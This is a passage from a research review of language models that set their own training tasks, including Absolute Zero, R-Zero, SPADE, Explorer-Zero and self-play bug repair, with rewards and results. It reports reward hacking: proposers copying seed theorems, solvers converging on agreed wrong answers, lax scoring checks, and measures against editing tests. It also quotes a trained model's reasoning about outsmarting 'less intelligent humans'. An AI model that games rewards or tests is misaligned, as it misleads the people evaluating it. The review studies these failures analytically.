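*CompassPlay* (2026) tested a different reward on the same 3,323 theorems. Its proposer reads a theorem that the solver has already proved, called the seed, and writes a new one. Training on the new theorem's proof would change the solver's weights in some direction, and the reward is higher the closer that direction is to the one from training on the seed's proof. This was meant to favour problems that build useful skills over problems that are merely difficult.

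Copying the seed is the simplest way to match its direction, and by round 75, 96% of the theorems that qualified for a reward were near copies, many with only the names changed. Both roles were succeeding by their own measures while the solver learned little, as in Pollack and Blair's account of a teacher and student who settle for easy questions. Under a reward for difficulty alone, the share of near copies had fallen below 1% by round 40.

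The remedy was to multiply the reward by a measure of novelty:

r = cos(g, g_seed) × (1 − J)

The first factor compares the two directions and equals 1 when they are the same. J is the share of symbols the two statements have in common. A copy that shares 90% of its symbols with the seed can therefore keep at most a tenth of the reward. With this change, the system solved as many targets as it had in 150 rounds with the difficulty reward, using 40% less computing time. Each method had only one run, so the size of the saving is uncertain.

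### General-purpose models in 2026

While researchers worked on these specialised provers, general-purpose language models began to solve research problems. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes the first recognised case of an AI solving, by itself, an Erdős problem that had no known solution. Harmonic's Lean prover, Aristotle, produced the proof in January 2026 with help from a response by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro.

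Tsoukalas and colleagues compared AlphaProof more directly with a system they built, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro drafts a Lean proof, reads the error messages and tries again. The full version could also call on AlphaProof and kept a pool of promising drafts. It solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, for a few hundred dollars each. They then tried simpler versions on those nine problems. Gemini and Lean by themselves solved all of them, while AlphaProof's tree search by itself solved none.

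The test was not entirely fair to AlphaProof, which ran with a small computing budget and without training on variations. The full system was also two to five times cheaper than the basic one on two of the problems. Still, a general model with a proof checker could evidently do much of what once seemed to require a specially trained search. Tsoukalas and colleagues attribute this to better language models and feedback from Lean. They explain how their system uses Gemini but not how Google trained Gemini, so their results can't be credited to self-play.

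The M3 model from MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, scored above the gold-medal threshold on the problems from the 2025 International and 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiads. MiniMax's *MaxProof* attributes the progress to a better base model, a learned verifier that judges proofs, training in how to refine them, and a search over candidate proofs. None of these requires a model to set its own problems.

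General-purpose models produced much larger results later in 2026. Those results are evidence of what language models can do in mathematics, but they are not evidence of what self-play contributed unless the developers report that the models learned from problems the models themselves posed.

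## Absolute Zero and models that set their own coding tasks

The Absolute Zero Reasoner is a clearer case of a general-purpose language model learning from problems it posed itself. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a pretrained model write small programs and answer questions about them, and used a Python interpreter to supply the right answers. The model got better at coding and, more surprisingly, at mathematics. Most of the gain seems to come from practising on checked tasks, though, and little from learning to set better ones. Training can also fail completely if it includes faulty tasks.

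### Three questions about one program

Every task consists of a program, an input and an output. The model usually proposes the program and the input, and Python runs them to find the output. The solver then sees only part of this and has to supply the rest. Suppose the program counts the vowels in a word:

| Task type | What the solver sees | What it must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | The program and the input "banana" | The output, 3 |
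| Abduction | The program and the output 3 | An input, such as "banana" or "potato" |
| Induction | A short description, and the examples "banana" → 3 and "sky" → 0 | A program that also gives 2 for "tree" and 4 for "queue" |

In an abduction task, Python runs the program on the solver's input and accepts any input that gives the right output. In an induction task, half of the examples are hidden from the solver, so a program that only lists the answers it has seen will fail.

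In one abduction task, the model had written a program that searches a list of numbers for a run with a given total, and the solver had to find an input that made it return 1. The solver worked through the program with the list [1, 2] and a target of 1 and concluded that it would return nothing. After several more attempts, it found that [2, −1, 1] with the same target would work. This answer counted even though the proposer had used a different input.

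Python also filters the tasks. It runs each proposed program twice and rejects it if it crashes, returns nothing or gives two different outputs. The filter also bans some packages that could damage the system. Programs that pass go into a store. Each time the proposer writes a new program, it sees a few of the stored ones and is told to write something different. Each task takes a single answer, unlike the many-step tasks that a later system, SPADE, generates.

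### The two rewards

If s is the solver's solve rate on a task, the proposer's reward is

r_propose = 1 − s if 0 < s < 1, and 0 otherwise

The reward is therefore highest for tasks that the solver only occasionally gets right. Bailey and colleagues later used nearly the same formula in Lean and found that it needed a guide model to keep the problems useful.

The solver receives 1 for a correct answer and −0.5 for a wrong one. Either role receives −1 if its response doesn't follow the required format.

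One network plays both roles, so both rewards change the same weights. To keep the easier kinds of task from dominating, the training method compares each reward r with the average μ for the same role and task type, and divides by the standard deviation σ:

A = (r − μ) / σ

Suppose the solver gets 80% of deduction tasks right but only 20% of induction tasks. A correct deduction then has an A of 0.5 and a correct induction has an A of 2, so the rarer success changes the network more.

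### Gains in coding and mathematics

Zhao and colleagues tested the models on three sets of coding problems and six sets of maths problems, all written by people. The overall score is the mean of the coding and maths averages.

| Starting model | Coding (%) | Maths (%) | Overall gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 | 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 3B | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 | 5.7 |
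| Qwen2.5, 7B | 52.0 → 55.2 | 27.5 → 38.4 | 7.0 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 7B | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 14B | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 | 13.2 |

The 7B Coder version scored 50.4% overall, compared with 48.6% for Open-Reasoner-Zero, the best earlier model of that size, which had trained on 57,000 human-curated maths problems. But Open-Reasoner-Zero had started from the ordinary Qwen2.5 model, and Absolute Zero scored only 46.8% from that start. Among models that started from the Coder version of Qwen2.5, Absolute Zero led by about six points. Its self-set tasks were therefore competitive with human ones, but the comparison doesn't show that they were better.

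The improvement in maths is striking because the model had practised only on code. Zhao and colleagues contrast it with models trained on human coding problems, whose maths scores rose by 0.65 points on average. Most of those models started from a version of Qwen tuned to follow instructions, which already scored 37% in maths and so had less room to improve. The two that started from the Coder version gained about four points, still far less than Absolute Zero's 15.2.

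### What "zero data" leaves out

"Zero data" describes only the reinforcement learning. Before that training began, the 7B Coder model could already solve more than half of the coding problems, because it had learned from a huge amount of human text and code. AlphaGo Zero, by contrast, began with random weights. The only example Zhao and colleagues gave their model was a program that returns its input unchanged, and they note that the model could have started without it. A network with random weights would almost never write a program that runs, so it could not have started without an example.

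The gains also depended on the starting model. Llama improved much less than Qwen, and the larger Coder models improved more than the smaller ones. Self-play may therefore have made existing abilities more reliable without adding many new ones.

Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

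pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose training raises p, the model's chance of solving a problem in a single attempt, from 0.1 to 0.6. Given 50 attempts, the original model would already have solved the problem more than 99% of the time. A problem that only the trained model can solve, however many attempts the original model gets, would be better evidence of a new ability.

Chae and colleagues found that Absolute Zero models did better than their base models when given few attempts. With many attempts, the base models did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Models trained by reinforcement learning on curated problems tend to fall further behind their base models when given many attempts. Absolute Zero models may lose less because self-play keeps producing new kinds of task.

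Chae and colleagues conclude that the base model limits what self-play can achieve, and they argue formally that training cannot produce solutions that the base model gives zero probability. That limit rules out very little, because a language model gives nearly every text some tiny probability. Their test results are more informative, but they cover only models with 3 and 7 billion parameters.

Self-play left about 46% of the 7B model's parameters unchanged, fewer than reinforcement learning on curated tasks does but more than supervised training does. Both kinds of reinforcement learning made the models' outputs less varied over time, which can leave them exploring too little to keep learning. Outputs lost variety more slowly in a 3B model whose proposer role received no training.

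When a model sets its own tasks, there is also nobody choosing what it practises. Zhao and colleagues noticed several worrying passages in the trained Llama model's reasoning, including one about how to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". They took this as a reason for continued oversight, though the passage doesn't establish that the model had this goal, since it could have learned the phrasing from human text.

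### How much the proposer needs to learn

Zhao and colleagues removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered, using the ordinary 7B model:

| Version | Overall score (%) |
|---|---|
| Before self-play | 39.8 |
| Deduction tasks only | 43.3 |
| No past examples for the proposer | 43.8 |
| Only the solver role trained | 45.4 |
| Full system | 46.8 |

Training only the solver raised the score by 5.6 points, compared with 7 for training both the solver and the proposer. Task variety mattered more than training the proposer, since the score fell further when the proposer saw no past examples or wrote only one kind of task. The solver-only version still benefited from some change in the proposer, because both roles use the same weights.

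Chae and colleagues nevertheless regard the proposer as critical. Its tasks became harder during training, as they should in a useful curriculum. But when the researchers changed the proposer's reward to favour a solve rate of one half, final accuracy fell by 2%. The solve rate shows whether the solver can learn from a task, but not whether what it learns is useful.

*CompassPlay* addresses this with the same comparison of weight changes that it used in Lean. There the proposer learned to copy the theorems it was compared with, but for coding the comparison is with 32 human-written maths problems that the proposer never sees. Suppose the solver had only two weights and training on those problems would change them in the direction (1, 0). A task that changes them in the direction (3, 4) would earn 0.6, while one with the direction (0, 5) would earn nothing because it changes only the other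 weight. Absolute Zero would reward both tasks equally if the solver got each right half the time.

*CompassPlay* reports these average accuracies for the 7B Coder model, using somewhat different tests from Zhao and colleagues:

| Training | Coding (%) | Maths (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before self-play | 46.6 | 40.5 |
| Only the solver role trained | 55.0 | 48.0 |
| Absolute Zero's reward | 56.9 | 47.7 |
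| CompassPlay's reward | 58.4 | 50.4 |

In maths, Absolute Zero's reward did no better than training only the solver. CompassPlay's coding advantage over Absolute Zero is fairly consistent across three runs of each method. Its 2.7-point maths advantage is less certain because CompassPlay's maths results typically varied by about that much between runs.

The extra calculation also increased the compute for a run from 71 to 95 GPU-hours. The two methods scored nearly the same after 60 GPU-hours, and CompassPlay led by less than a point on each measure after 69. Most of its advantage therefore came from longer training, during which it kept improving. CompassPlay is also no longer a zero-data method, because human-written problems determine which tasks earn a reward.

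A more direct approach is to train a copy of the solver on a group of tasks and measure the improvement. *CompassPlay* rebuilt one such method, SOAR, and found that 20 steps took 109 GPU-hours and left the model worse than at the start. The paper ran it only once and had to change parts of the original recipe, so this is weak evidence against the approach.

### R-Zero and answers chosen by vote

Python can check what a program prints but not the answer to a maths question written in ordinary language. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, replaced the interpreter with a vote. Their solver answers each question ten times, and the most common answer counts as correct. The proposer, a separate copy of the same starting model, earns most when half of the answers agree with the winner:

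r = max(0, 1 − 2|p − 1/2| − r_rep)

Here p is the share of answers that match the most common answer, and r_rep is a penalty for questions that resemble others in the same batch. Without the penalty, a question earns 1 if five of the ten answers agree and 0.2 if nine agree. The solver trains only on questions with between three and seven matching answers.

Voting works well if the solver's mistakes are scattered. If the solver is right 40% of the time and no single wrong answer comes close to 40%, the vote will usually pick the right answer. But if one wrong answer appears half the time, it will usually win, and training will make it more common.

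Huang and colleagues measured how often the winning answers were right, first using GPT-4o's answers as the reference and then Gemini's. They also tried one shared model in both roles. These results are for a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters:

| Round | Votes correct, by GPT-4o | Votes correct, by Gemini | Maths score | Votes correct, shared model | Maths score, shared model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
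| 1 | 79% | 71.0% | 48.1 | 63.4% | 47.3 |
| 2 | 69% | 56.2% | 48.4 | 46.6% | 47.0 |
| 3 | 63% | 48.8% | 49.1 | 32.6% | 45.6 |
| 4 | not reported | 42.2% | 46.5 | 33.8% | 43.9 |

GPT-4o and Gemini make mistakes too, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but both checks show a steep decline. One reason is that the questions became harder. The solver from round 1 answered 59% of round 1 questions correctly but only 47% of round 3 questions. *AERO* (2026) reports a similar decline in another system, where majority votes were right only 35% of the time by the fifth and last round.

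R-Zero still helped at first, raising the model's maths score from 42.6% to about 49%. Absolute Zero reached 46.4% from the same starting point. The test favoured R-Zero, though, because its training used maths questions, while Absolute Zero's used code.

Wrong answers may not fully explain the later decline. The 4B model was still improving in round 3, when about half of its votes were right. A 0.6B model began to get worse after round 1, when about 71% of its votes were right. Huang and colleagues suggest that training only on a model's own output also reduces variety and reinforces its biases. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), a follow-up, puts some human examples back into the process.

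### Seven combinations of reward and task filter

Absolute Zero and R-Zero differ in several ways, so comparing them can't show why voting becomes unreliable. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) varied the rewards and the task filter separately. They trained a 4B Qwen3 model to write Python programs and predict their output. The solver's reward depended either on whether its answer matched Python's or on how many of its 16 attempts agreed. The proposer's reward was 1 minus the solver's success rate, measured against either Python's answer or the proposer's own claimed answer.

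With the filter on, a task entered training only if its program ran successfully and gave the same output twice. With the filter off, almost anything in the right format got in. Pu and colleagues tested seven of the eight possible combinations, both in Python and in a very simple language they had designed to remove several possible causes of failure:

| Proposer's reward uses | Solver's reward uses | Filter | Accuracy in Python | Accuracy in the simple language |
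|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | | about 0.14 | about 0.53 |
| Python's answer | Python's answer | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Python's answer | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Proposer's answer | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Python's answer | Python's answer | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Proposer's answer | Python's answer | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Python's answer | Agreement | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
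| Proposer's answer | Agreement | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

(In the simple language, its own interpreter takes the place of Python.)

In Python, the filter determined whether the model learned or failed completely, whatever the rewards were. The third trained version is especially surprising because it reached 0.67 even though neither role's reward used Python's answer. Python helped only by filtering the programs used for training. On well-behaved programs, the solver's most common answer was presumably right often enough to learn from.

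### Why agreement on a wrong answer pays

Under the agreement reward, an attempt that matches k of the 16 attempts, including itself, earns k/16. Suppose the solver's attempts at one task divide like this:

| Answer | Attempts | Reward for each | Gap from the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A common wrong answer | 10 | 0.625 | +0.164 |
| The right answer | 4 | 0.25 | −0.211 |
| Two other wrong answers | 1 each | 0.0625 | −0.398 |

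Training makes the common wrong answer more likely and the right answer less likely. Once all 16 attempts give that wrong answer, each earns the maximum reward of 1 and every gap is zero, so the reward no longer changes the solver. In the unfiltered runs with this reward, the difference between the solver's reward and its real accuracy reached nearly 1 within about 200 steps.

A solver that trains on Python's answers fails for another reason. Without the filter, the proposer writes programs whose output can vary between runs, such as one that turns a set of words into a list with no fixed order, so even a perfect solver can't reliably predict the result. Pu and colleagues' formula encourages this by giving the proposer the full reward of 1 for a program that the solver never predicts correctly. Absolute Zero would give no reward for such a program, so Pu and colleagues' version was probably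 more likely to collapse once they removed the filter.

### Why a better-informed proposer failed faster

Among the unfiltered Python runs that rewarded agreement, the one whose proposer used Python's answers collapsed faster. Pu and colleagues call this the "Grounded Proposer Paradox". They attribute it to such a proposer writing cleaner, more regular programs, which make it easier for the solver to settle on the same answer every time. The solver's reward doesn't depend on whether that answer is correct.

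This explanation needs more evidence. It rests on two runs that differ in the proposer's reward, and it fits poorly with Pu and colleagues' other claim that agreement is easiest on ambiguous programs. The final scores in the simple language are also evidence against it, with 0.38 for the better-informed proposer and 0.18 for the other.

### What the simple language changes

The simple language has 15 operators and two whole-number variables, and every valid program returns a single whole number. For example, MAX(x, MUL(y, y)) returns 4 when x is 3 and y is 2. The model had never seen this language in pretraining, and programs written in it always return the same output for the same inputs.

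Training on agreement still failed without the filter, so the failure doesn't depend on ambiguous programs. But solvers trained on the interpreter's answers stayed close to their starting accuracy of 0.53. The 0.50 and 0.58 in the table each come from 150 test problems, so their margin of error is several points, and 0.58 is hard to distinguish from the 0.60 of the weakest filtered run.

The claim that no reward is enough without a filter therefore holds for Python but not for every language. If a language's rules guarantee one clear answer to every question, an honest reward can prevent collapse without a filter, although it did not clearly produce learning in this test. Board games give the same guarantee, since every finished game has a definite result. A filter can provide this guarantee for Python programs, but it does not prevent useless tasks, as the strange but provable theorems in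 Lean showed.

### Small leaks and a shortage of tasks

In the version where neither reward used Python's answer, Pu and colleagues also let through some of the rejected programs. With 5% admitted, the gap between reward and real accuracy on the training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on the test programs hardly changed. Test accuracy was still 0.65 with 20% admitted, but fell to 0.004 with 40%. Even then, a broader average over several kinds of test was 0.33, slightly above its starting level, so that average alone would not have revealed the failure.

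In another run, they kept the filter strict for 150 steps and then let 5% of the rejected programs through. Accuracy matched the strict run until step 400, then fell to 0.48 by step 500, compared with 0.69 in the strict run. Part of this drop may be chance, since letting 5% through from the start did almost no harm.

Even with a strict filter, the model stopped learning at about step 440. It learned quickly for about 160 steps, then more slowly from stored tasks. By the time it stopped, fewer than 1% of the proposer's tasks qualified for training. Loosening the filter did not help, because there were too few new tasks at the right difficulty.

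### Whether this is self-play

In *Position*, the slides for a talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) describe proposer and solver training as "not real self-play". They argue that it is not a zero-sum game, has no Nash equilibrium and is closer to a model designing its own curriculum.

Absolute Zero is closer to a zero-sum game than this suggests. As a task's solve rate rises, the solver gains and the proposer loses. The exception is that the proposer earns nothing for a task that is never solved, which stops it from writing impossible tasks. The objection fits R-Zero better, because its proposer earns most at 50% agreement and has no reason to push agreement lower. Other systems are fully competitive, such as the one in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025), which makes the two roles direct opponents.

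The point about Nash equilibrium is wrong if taken literally, since every finite game has at least one, zero-sum or not. But these systems have no guarantee that an equilibrium is a good outcome. For example, Pollack and Blair's teacher and student are in equilibrium when they settle for easy questions.

*Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) traces the term "asymmetric self-play" to earlier work in robotics, where one learner sets goals for another and earns a reward when the other fails to reach them. *GASP* (2026) places Absolute Zero in the same tradition. Absolute Zero is also self-play in the sense that versions of the learner set its tasks.

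"Curriculum" is nevertheless a better description than "self-play" of how Absolute Zero improves. In Go, a copy of the learner has to find good moves to win, so playing against it tests the learner's moves. Absolute Zero's proposer only has to write a question of the right difficulty. Training the proposer added little to the results, which suggests that the solver gained mainly from a supply of varied, checkable exercises. The success of self-play in Go is therefore weak evidence about how much this method can improve a model.

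The paper behind the talk, *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026), still uses the term self-play, and argues that a curriculum isn't enough either, because a proposer can make tasks harder while repeating the same pattern. Liu and colleagues want each round to contain more "learnable information", meaning patterns that a model of limited size can extract and reuse. There is very little of it in programs that return their input, which offer almost nothing to learn, or in random digits, which can't be predicted.

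Liu and colleagues estimate this quantity from how much a model's prediction error falls as it trains on the tasks. In a small experiment with Absolute Zero's three task types, induction tasks contained the most learnable information. The amount fluctuated widely over repeated rounds of self-play and did not grow steadily. They recommend improving the proposer along with the solver, enlarging the model as it learns, and letting it seek outside information. They did not train a system that does all this, and they acknowledge that the measure is new and that some of what it counts may not help a model solve problems.

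## SPADE and models that write their own training environments

In Absolute Zero, a model set itself single questions about short programs, and Python computed the answers. In *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the model writes a whole interactive environment as a program, including what each action does and how to score the result, and then learns to act in it. The model supplies both the simulator and the win signal, which in board games come from the rules. This gives it an almost unlimited supply of practice, but nothing outside the program guarantees that a high score means the model did the right thing.

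### An environment written as a program

SPADE uses one language model as both designer and agent. The designer writes a Python program with two main functions, "reset" and "step". "Reset" sets up a new episode and returns an opening description. "Step" takes an action, updates the program's state, and returns a new description, a score and whether the episode is over. In a word-guessing game, for example, "reset" picks a secret word. Each call to "step" compares a guess with that word, reports which letters match, and gives a score of 1 if the guess is right. The agent then plays the game, and training in both roles updates the same weights.

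Other environments simulate a bank, a shop or a help desk. The program defines tools (one might transfer money between accounts), a database that the tools change, and three to five requests from an imaginary user. Each new request arrives only after a check on the database confirms that the agent has completed the previous one.

MuZero also worked without a ready-made simulator, but it learned to predict a real game. SPADE's programs run exactly as written and don't have to match anything external.

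### The gap between play with and without a hint

For each environment e, the designer also writes a hint h. It can see the program's code while doing so, and its instructions are to describe the key idea without giving the exact answer. The agent then plays 16 times with the hint and 16 times without it. The designer's basic reward is the difference between the average scores:

r_D(e) = r̄_A(e | h) − r̄_A(e)

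The gap is zero if an environment is impossible, because the agent fails even with the hint, and also if it is trivial, because the agent succeeds without it. The designer therefore gets the most reward for tasks that the agent can't yet do alone but can do with some guidance. Pollack and Blair's teacher, by contrast, did best by asking questions that were either too easy or too hard. An earlier method, PAIRED, avoided both problems by comparing two separately trained agents, while SPADE needs only one.

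In the actual training runs, the gap made up only part of the reward:

r = 0.6 D(w) + 0.4 min(1, max(0, r_D)/0.15)

Here w is the agent's win rate without the hint. D is 1 when w is between 40% and 60%, and falls steadily to 0 at 15% and 85%. The table applies this formula to five environments, treating the average score as the win rate. The last two pairs of scores come from SPADE's logs, and the others are invented.

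| Environment | Score without hint | Score with hint | Gap | Reward in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible task | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trivial task | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Guessing a coin flip | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Audio task | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.76 |
| Fibre task | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.40 |

The hint narrowed the range of settings to search in the audio task and nearly revealed which measurements to make in the fibre task.

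The combined reward gives the coin flip 0.6, more than the fibre task earns, even though there is nothing to learn from it. The gap term is correctly zero, so all of this comes from the difficulty term. The gap is also noisy, because it is measured from only 16 plays with a hint and 16 without. If the agent wins half its games either way, a gap of 0.15 or more, enough for the full 0.4, will appear by chance about one time in five.

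Liu, Yu and colleagues prove a more encouraging result for an idealised version in which the gap is the only reward. They assume that hints always raise the agent to the best score it could learn to reach, and that it can learn to play as well without a hint as it does with one. At any equilibrium, the agent then plays every valid environment as well as it can, even without hints. Hints were less reliable in practice. The measured gap stayed positive for the largest model, which has 30 billion parameters, but was negative for long stretches with the 4B and 8B models, meaning that they played worse with the hint than without it.

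### What errors in the scoring code can do

SPADE tests each program by starting it and sending it a few actions. If the program crashes, the designer tries again, up to five times. About 85% of the games ran exactly as the model wrote them, and automatic repairs fixed most of the rest. Tool-use environments go through two more tests. The first runs every success check on the starting state and rejects the environment if any check crashes under every random seed tried. In the second, a language model looks for requests that the agent could never complete or that count as complete before it acts.

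It is harder to catch a program that runs smoothly but scores the wrong thing. The designer's instructions warn against several such mistakes:

- A check looks for the word "laptop" in a list that contains only structured records. It is always false, so the agent can never finish.
- A check requires at least five monitors in stock when the shop starts with eight. The agent gets credit for doing nothing.
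- A user asks for a visit "next week", but the check requires a date after a cutoff that nothing in the environment reveals.

A check that the agent can never satisfy mostly wastes computation. A lax check is worse, since training then makes careless work more likely.

Two environments that Liu, Yu and colleagues print as examples have lax or faulty checks. In one, the user asks the agent to pay an invoice from a checking account, but the check confirms only that the invoice was paid, so paying from the wrong account earns the same score. In the other, from near the end of training, the user asks for all new high-priority support tickets, and the check requires the number of such tickets to be two. Searching for tickets doesn't change how many there are, so the check either passed already or couldn't be passed by searching.

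The designer's reward offers some protection against faulty checks. If one lets the agent win every time, the gap is zero and so is the difficulty term. But if the agent happens to find a shortcut half the time, the faulty environment looks ideally difficult. And the missing check on the account may hardly affect the win rate. A language model judged 97% to 98% of SPADE's games to be well-posed. That is reassuring about the games, but it is still a model's opinion and doesn't cover the tool-use environments.

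### Outside documents and a memory of past environments

SPADE gives the designer a document to base each environment on. It uses 15,000 mathematics and science documents for the games and 15,000 documents about code for tool use. For example, a web post about a car someone co-owned with an elderly grandfather became a game about a legal dispute, and a textbook exercise about a heated gas became a simulated laboratory.

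The designer is also given some of its earlier environments, chosen because their hints made a large difference, and writes variations on them. The documents mainly supply new subjects, and these earlier environments help the designer find the right difficulty.

The environments were much less varied without documents. Liu, Yu and colleagues estimated that 68 of every hundred environments were effectively different from one another in the version with documents, compared with 4 in the version without. At one point, the version without documents wrote the same rotating-maze game 41 times in a row.

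With documents and memory, the designer improved during training. The share of environments that the agent won between 20% and 80% of the time rose from 16% to 31%. The share of physics environments whose opening description included the formula the agent needed fell from 25% to 5%. But even at the end, more than two thirds of the environments were outside the useful range of difficulty.

### Results against fixed environments

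Liu, Yu and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models on games and tested them on eight sets of problems in mathematics, science, coding and puzzles. The strongest comparison was RLVE, a set of 400 human-built environments whose difficulty adjusts to the learner.

| Model size | Before training | RLVE | SPADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 38.9 | 42.5 | 44.1 |
| 8B | 49.8 | 53.8 | 55.5 |
| 30B | 50.2 | 53.0 | 58.3 |

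SPADE beat RLVE by 5.3 points at 30B but by less than 2 points at the smaller sizes. About four fifths of the 30B model's total gain with SPADE came from the four puzzle sets, which most resemble the games it trained on. It improved by 5.4 points in science and 4.1 in coding, but its gains in competition mathematics were only about one point. RLVE made the 30B model worse at all four non-puzzle tests, which accounts for nearly half of SPADE's lead on those tests.

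In a separate experiment with tool-use environments, the 30B model scored 13.9 points higher than the untrained model on ACEBench-Agent, a test of multi-step tasks, rising from 62.0 to 75.9. Gains on two other tool-use tests were 5.7 and 3.6 points. Liu, Yu and colleagues did not train a fixed-environment baseline of their own for tool use, so the result shows that the practice helped, but not that it helped more than a fixed set would have. They also told the designer to write the general kind of task that such tests contain, although it never saw the test problems.

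### What happened without each part of SPADE

The next table gives the 30B model's average score on the same eight tests when Liu, Yu and colleagues changed part of the system. For each version, they report the checkpoint with the best average on these tests, so all the trained versions look somewhat better than they would on fresh problems.

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full SPADE | 58.3 |
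| Different designer reward, without hints | 55.9 |
| Two kinds of skill instead of six | 53.7 |
| No documents | 53.5 |
| No memory | 53.2 |
| Fixed set of environments written by GPT-5.5 | 53.0 |
| Before training | 50.2 |
| No memory and no designer training | 40.5 |

The alternative reward without hints achieved about 70% of the gain, so hints helped, but most of the improvement did not depend on them. Removing either the documents or the memory lowered performance by about five points.

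The most surprising result is in the last row, which differs from the "no memory" version only in leaving the designer role untrained. It scored 12.7 points lower than that version and ended up worse than the original model. In Absolute Zero, by contrast, training the proposer had added little. SPADE's designer may have more to learn because it has to write a much longer program. But an untrained designer isn't necessarily harmful, since the fixed GPT-5.5 environments still improved the model. Part of the drop may be due to a problem with that run.

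The comparison with GPT-5.5 does not isolate the effect of adapting environments to the learner either, because the GPT-5.5 set was much less varied. It had about 12 effectively different environments per hundred, compared with SPADE's 68.

### Explorer-Zero and goals that the proposer has reached

A model can also set its own goals in an environment that people have built, which avoids errors in model-written simulators and scoring code. *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, October 2026) takes this approach. Its proposer first explores the environment, then states a task and carries it out. The state it reaches becomes the goal, so every task has at least one known solution.

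Suppose the proposer is in a simulated kitchen. It picks up an apple, cools it in the fridge and puts it on a table, saving a checkpoint after each of the first two steps. The solver starts from the same kitchen and sees only a description of the task. It succeeds if its changes to the kitchen match the proposer's. If it fails, its reward is the fraction of checkpoints it reached.

If only success were rewarded, four failed attempts would all score zero and the solver would learn nothing from them. With checkpoint rewards, attempts that reached 0, 1, 1 and 2 of the two checkpoints would score 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, so training could favour the one that got furthest. A weakness of this rule is that the last attempt would score as much as a success, even though it never put the apple on the table.

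The proposer gets the highest reward for tasks that are solved half the time, much as in R-Zero. It also gets small bonuses for checkpoints and for using different kinds of action. A filter rejects tasks with redundant checkpoints or with objects the proposer never encountered.

Liu, Belli and colleagues tested the method in ALFWorld (household tasks), ScienceWorld (simple science experiments) and AppWorld (simulated phone and computer apps). They used 4-billion-parameter models in the first two and reported results for a 30-billion-parameter model in AppWorld. Self-Challenging is an earlier method whose task-writer does not learn.

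| Training | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1% | 7.0% | 25.2% |
| R-Zero | 24.3% | 24.8% | 47.3% |
| Self-Challenging | 66.4% | 35.7% | 51.9% |
| Explorer-Zero | 85.1% | 42.9% | 59.7% |
| Human-written tasks | 95.7% | 49.6% | 62.7% |
| Explorer-Zero, then human-written tasks | 98.6% | 63.3% | 69.2% |

Explorer-Zero nearly matched training on human-written tasks in AppWorld, but not in the other two. Training with Explorer-Zero first and then on the human-written tasks worked best in all three, though this also gave the model 200 extra steps of training.

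In AppWorld, the success rate was 29.5% when the proposer wrote tasks without exploring, 45.8% when it could explore, and 59.7% when checkpoints were added as well. The checkpoints helped mainly with the most complicated tasks. Because the checkpoints changed both the tasks and the solver's reward, the experiment can't separate the two effects.

Explorer-Zero still depends on human work. People built all three of its environments, and AppWorld's creators spent five months producing its data. Explorer-Zero can only find new things to do in an existing environment, whereas SPADE can invent a new environment for almost any subject.

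### Planting and repairing software bugs

Existing software offers a much larger supply of ready-made environments. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, published in December 2025 by Wei, Sun and colleagues, most of them at Meta, describes a system in which a single model plants bugs in real code and then learns to fix them.

The bug-planting role explores a project, works out how to run its tests and breaks some of the code. It also removes or weakens the tests that would reveal the bug. The repair role receives the missing tests as a description of what the code should do, and succeeds if all the tests pass afterwards.

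Several checks confirm that the bug is real. The tests must pass on the original code, and at least a set number must fail after the change. For each altered file, restoring only that file must make at least one failing test pass, which rules out irrelevant changes. Before scoring a repair, the system restores the original test files so that the solver can't pass by editing them. It also deletes the project's history, where the solver could find the original code.

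If the solver fixes a bug in a share s of its attempts, the bug-planter's reward is

r = 1 − 1.8s, if 0 < s < 1

It is −0.8 if the solver always or never succeeds, and −1 if the bug fails the checks. A bug that the solver fixes once in eight attempts therefore earns 0.775, and one that it fixes four times earns 0.1. The bug-planter can't safely aim for the hardest solvable bugs, however, because eight attempts may all fail by chance. For a bug that the solver fixes with probability p, the expected reward is

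1 − 1.8p − 1.8(1 − p)⁸

This is highest when p is about 0.26, so the best target is a bug that the solver fixes about a quarter of the time.

Wei and colleagues trained a 32B coding model this way. Its success rate rose by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, two sets of real software problems. It consistently scored higher than a version trained on human-written problem descriptions and tests from the same projects. The test problems were written in ordinary English, which the self-play tasks never used, so the model's skill transferred to a different way of describing a problem.

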